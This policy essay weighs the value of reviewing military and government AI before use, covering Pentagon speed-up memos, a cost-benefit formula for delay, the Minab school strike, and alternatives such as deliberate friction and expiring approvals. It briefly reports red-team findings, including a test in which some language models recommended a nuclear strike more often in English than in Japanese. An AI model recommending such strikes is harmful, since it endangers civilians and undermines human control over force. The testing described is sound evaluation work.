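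In AI testing, people from different groups sometimes notice different problems. Joy Buolamwini began studying facial analysis after a system failed to detect her own dark-skinned face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify people by gender, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In a 2024 study of attacks on chatbots, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that raters who belonged to the group an attack was aimed at judged more often than other raters that the model had broken its rules. This shows that the choice of raters changes the result, but it doesn't show which raters were right.

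A test team can also lack language skills. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in a fictional resource crisis, where only the language changed. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A team that worked only in English could have missed this difference.

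Jensen and colleagues' test was incomplete despite expert review. Specialists in international relations wrote and checked the scenarios, and military officers judged every one in their sample valid, but the arms-control questions offered only cooperation or refusal. A diplomat might well have asked for the option of a conditional offer.

These cases support adding people with particular knowledge to a team of experts, rather than replacing the experts with a random group. They don't show how many more faults a mixed team would find, or at what cost. A government could measure that fairly cheaply by hiding 20 known faults in a test version of a benefits system. It would give one copy to a panel of engineers and another to a panel of engineers, caseworkers and claimants, then count the faults each panel found in a week.

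## When is review worth the delay?

While those two panels look for the hidden faults, caseworkers have to work without the new system. A week's delay does little harm in a benefits office, but in a war it can get people killed. In 2026 the Pentagon decided it had been waiting too long for AI.

### The case for speed

Suppose testers hold back software that detects attack drones for two months to look for a fault that might kill five soldiers. If drones that the software would have detected kill ten soldiers in that time, the review has done more harm than good. Nobody is likely to hold an inquiry into those ten deaths, because the software was not in use. An official risks her career by approving a faulty system but risks much less by delaying a good one, so a bureaucracy can easily become too slow.

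The Pentagon has historically been slow to approve weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Armed forces designed most of their purchasing rules for large machines, such as the US Air Force's F-35, which began as a concept in the mid-1990s and first arrived in 2011 (Goussac and Boulanin). GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms and still developed weapons slowly, one stage after another.

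*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) cites evidence from the war in Ukraine that an armed force can adapt its drones, software and electronic warfare within days. The Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) argues that the older American model, built on large drones costing millions of dollars each, no longer guarantees dominance. AI makes it even harder for review to keep pace, because a model benefits from retraining on fresh battlefield data, and testing one version can take longer than the vendor needs to build the next. Reviewers may then approve a model that is already out of date.

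Rivals may also skip the review. The Trump administration says America's competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight. But being first may matter less than this suggests. According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that the advantage of being first soon disappears.

His argument doesn't establish how harmful a delay is, which depends on when the enemy starts working on a countermeasure. Suppose a new system gives an advantage for six months before the enemy can counter it. If the enemy starts work only after meeting the system in battle, a two-month review mostly postpones the advantage. But if the enemy is already working on a countermeasure, the review shortens the advantage by a third.

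### What the Pentagon changed

Hegseth told officials in his strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which ordered the "any lawful use" clause, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). "Imperfect alignment" presumably means AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Officials must be able to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release and must rank many of their AI projects by speed and impact.

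The memo lists "blockers" to eliminate, including obstacles in security approval, testing, certification and contracting. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive tests that Congress requires. But the legal review that checks new weapons against the law of war has rested on Pentagon policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton, and so does the senior officials' review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The memo mentions neither review, though its wording seems broad enough to cover both. If the board waived the legal review, the law of war would still bind the Pentagon.

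Hegseth's main reason was that the Pentagon should treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This is sensible because it counts a late system as a danger alongside a faulty one. Emil Michael's version, in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, was that "speed defines victory in the AI era". That leaves no obvious way to decide when a test is worth the delay.

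Tillipman objects that the memo treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. It also turns safeguards that used to apply to every project into exceptions that officials negotiate case by case. This takes more expert judgement than following a rule, and the Pentagon is losing the purchasing staff who have that judgement. Her criticism applies to the board more than to the goal of speed. The board could usefully waive a security check that another office has already completed, but it could also waive a test that nobody has done, and the memo gives it no standard for telling the two apart. The memo also doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require the board to report them to Congress.

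On 5 June President Trump issued a broader order that also covers the intelligence agencies (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, approved of the order's emphasis on testing and control but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen" (Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

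The order gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Shanahan thought this was long enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to US forces.

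The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a revised directive by early December. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current. The Pentagon may have an unpublished draft, but the 2023 directive applies until it issues a replacement, so the missed deadline has kept the existing safeguards in place.

Other plans have gone ahead. In an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The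 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Weighing a delay

A simple formula shows what Hegseth and his critics disagree about. Review before use is worth the delay when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *B* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, *d* is the chance that review finds it, and *L* is the loss if the faulty system enters service. *B* is the benefit of using the system for a month, and *t* is the delay in months. *L* and *B* must be in the same unit, such as lives or money. The formula assumes that finding the fault prevents the whole loss.

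The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | *B* | *t* | Gain | Cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| The system is twice as useful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 | No |
| As useful, with a review twice as fast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
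| As useful, with a fast but superficial review | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Twice as useful and twice as dangerous | 0.1 | 0.5 | 400 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 12 | Yes |

War makes review less worthwhile only if it raises the benefit of using a system more than it raises the possible harm. Supporters of speed tend to assume that it does, but a force that uses targeting software on twice as many buildings doubles the harm from a fault as well as the benefit. The gain from review then rises as fast as the loss from delay. The benefit may well rise more than the possible harm for software that protects a base from drones, but this is less likely for software that proposes buildings to bomb.

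A fast review is worth having if it still finds the faults, and doing both usually requires hiring more testers. The Pentagon's testing office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the projects on a fast-track purchasing route (Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)). The following year Hegseth cut its staff. Cutting testers can shorten the review on paper, but it lowers *d*.

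Nobody knows *p* exactly before the tests, but an official only has to judge whether it is above the threshold at which review is worth the delay. In the ordinary case, that threshold is a 6% chance of a serious fault, and if the system is twice as useful, it is 12%. The vendor and the project's manager usually supply the estimates, and both gain from early use, so someone else should check whether they have understated the risk or exaggerated the benefit.

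Delay is easier to justify in a benefits office, where no enemy is racing to field a rival system. Australia's government collected about A$751 million under Robodebt over roughly four years, or about A$16 million a month. Waiting six months for a court to rule on income averaging would have postponed collecting less than A$100 million, which the government had no right to anyway. The scheme eventually cost more than A$2.4 billion.

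Review can also save time. Wood and Hamilton point out that if review starts only when a system is ready for use, any defect may force engineers to redo every version built on it. An early check that adds a week to the design could avoid months of this work. The formula includes the added week but leaves out the time saved.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's result doesn't depend on who chose the numbers. A defence ministry could estimate everything honestly and field a system that passes without asking anyone outside the ministry how many mistaken deaths were acceptable. People may reasonably want a say in that even if their involvement would not change the result. Giving them that say makes the decision legitimate, which can justify a delay even if the review finds no faults.

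Expected-harm calculations also handle irreversible harm poorly. They treat a 10% chance of 200 deaths the same as 20 certain deaths, though a government might fear the 10% chance more, particularly if the 200 deaths could start a wider war. An office can repay a wrongly collected debt with interest, but it cannot undo a strike. Waiting also preserves a choice, since a ministry that holds a system back this month can still use it next month.

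*B* depends on how rivals react to what a government does. Suppose the monthly benefit is 3 if the rival also spends two months on review, but 6 if the rival fields its system at once. Review is then worth the delay for each side only if the other side reviews too. Both may skip it and end up with more faulty weapons and no lead over each other. Gallego warns that an enemy will look for faults to exploit, so a fault that would rarely cause problems by accident may cause them often in war.

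The formula also adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to the same people. Soldiers gain when targeting software arrives early, while civilians in another country suffer most of its errors and cannot vote for the government that accepted those errors. In a benefits office, the treasury gets the savings and claimants get the wrongful demands. An official who feels the benefit directly but only reads about the loss will tend to undercount it. A rushed system can also harm soldiers through friendly fire, so faster deployment is not always in their interest.

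### Seconds, weeks and years

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has 50 seconds, which is not enough time to consult a lawyer and perhaps not enough for an officer to study the screen. The ship's defences may have to fire automatically.

Several slower decisions come before those 50 seconds. Weeks earlier, a commander can decide which waters to allow automatic fire in, and testers can try the current software on recordings of civilian airliners. Years earlier, a legislature can decide whether ships may fire automatically at all, and whether the permission covers only missiles or also aircraft with people aboard. There may be time to deliberate about these rules even when there is none to deliberate about a particular shot.

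A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). When a weapon reacts within seconds, that person's main decision may have been to switch it on, so the rules for switching it on should get most of the scrutiny.

Some parts of a policy go out of date faster than others. A rule that names a model or a testing technique may last only a few months. Whether software may choose individual people as targets is a question about values, and a better model doesn't change the answer. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months, which would make even the yearly review that Trump ordered for Directive 3000.09 too slow. That concern applies more to the technical rules than to those about values.

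Early deliberation fails when the system people discussed is no longer in use. If a new model arrives every month and a review takes two months, reviewers finish with January's version when March's is already running. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes in training data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If retraining always counted as a modification, a force that retrained a weapon's software weekly would need 52 reviews a year.

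Wood and Hamilton propose making review continuous. Legal and operational advisers would work inside defence companies during development and give advice when the company wanted it, so that much of the evidence would be ready when the formal review began. This could shorten the delay without reducing the chance of finding a fault. But a company with something to hide would not ask, and an adviser who helped to design a system may find it hard to criticise. The advisers could speed up an independent review but should not replace it.

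Early deliberation also fails when a system is later put to new uses. A legislature might approve a language model for summarising intelligence reports, and analysts might then ask it which buildings to strike. This triggers no new review because nobody has installed a new weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Software would then need approval for each job it did in the chain. This change would delay some useful tools, but it would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 for decision-support systems.

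### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign in Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the death toll at over 170, most of them pupils; other counts are lower. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an unfinished military investigation had found the United States responsible.

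Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) also cited sources who thought that old targeting data had probably or possibly led to the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by early July, so claims about American responsibility and the cause are based on what officials and other sources told reporters about a preliminary inquiry.

The role of AI is much less clear. Klare reports that senior officials acknowledged the Pentagon used Maven during the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. That doesn't show that AI selected the school or made the mistake. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed that there was a school. But a reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt that the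 site was military.

Three anonymous sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's targeting platform itself contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it. The published evidence doesn't confirm their allegation.

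The value of a delay in this case does not depend on whether AI was involved. A school doesn't move, and the campaign's planners could check fixed targets before the first day. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a recent satellite image with the old record, 100 analysts could check 1,000 targets in about ten hours. Even if the whole campaign had to wait, the delay would matter little compared with the risk of bombing a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A mobile missile launcher would be a harder case, because it might move during that hour.

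The strike also supports one argument for faster AI. Software that compares satellite images could flag new walls around a building more quickly than a human analyst, and delaying a reliable tool of that kind could lead to civilian deaths. Reviewers would have to test it on old and incomplete records as well as good ones, because a model can work as designed and still list a building as a target years after it became a school.

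### Cheaper kinds of delay

A military can save time by slowing only the steps where an error would do the most damage, an approach sometimes called deliberate friction. It might apply when a target is near a school, when the evidence is old, or when an attack would widen the war. If 50 of 1,000 targets met such a condition and each needed another half-hour of review, this would add 25 hours of staff time, compared with 500 hours for reviewing the whole list this way.

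A review step has to be able to block an action. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, officers could dismiss the alerts and carry on. A platform could instead hold back any fixed target whose latest image was more than 90 days old until a named analyst recorded a new check. An officer under attack could bypass the rule by giving their name and a reason, which an auditor would later read. The 90-day limit is only an example, but too strict a limit would trigger so many checks that officers would learn to approve them without looking.

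Limited release lets people use a system for some jobs while testers work on the rest. In one case in the table, review is no longer worth the delay because the system is twice as useful. If 60% of that benefit comes from summarising reports for staff who check the originals, the Pentagon could release that function at once. Holding back only the target recommendations for two months would lose 4.8 in benefit instead of 12. If nearly all the possible harm comes from the recommendations, reviewing them would still gain almost 10, so the delay becomes worthwhile again. This works only if the software enforces the limit, because staff with access to a general model will try it on other tasks. A small trial can also miss a rare fault.

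In a real emergency, a government can approve a system before the review is finished and set the approval to expire. Trump's June memorandum already uses a time limit for a different purpose. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, but they may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The January memo sets no time limit on testing waivers. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers for autonomous weapons, but reporting a waiver doesn't cause it to expire.

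An emergency approval should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence. Otherwise it becomes permanent, because soldiers will have come to rely on the system and no official will want to take it away. A first approval might last 90 days, with a more senior official deciding on the first renewal and a committee of the legislature deciding on the second. Testers would have to start on the first day, or there would be no new evidence to review when the approval expired. Soldiers would also need a fallback in case it wasn't renewed.

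Reviewing a decision afterwards doesn't delay it, and when a decision is made in seconds, this may be the only review possible. It can find a pattern of errors and prevent the next one, but it comes too late for the first victims. It also depends on the armed force keeping records and letting someone else see them. More than four months after the Minab strike, the public was still learning about it from anonymous sources. When a legislature permits a system, it could set a deadline for reporting the findings of these reviews, with a classified version for its own committee if the full report has to stay secret.
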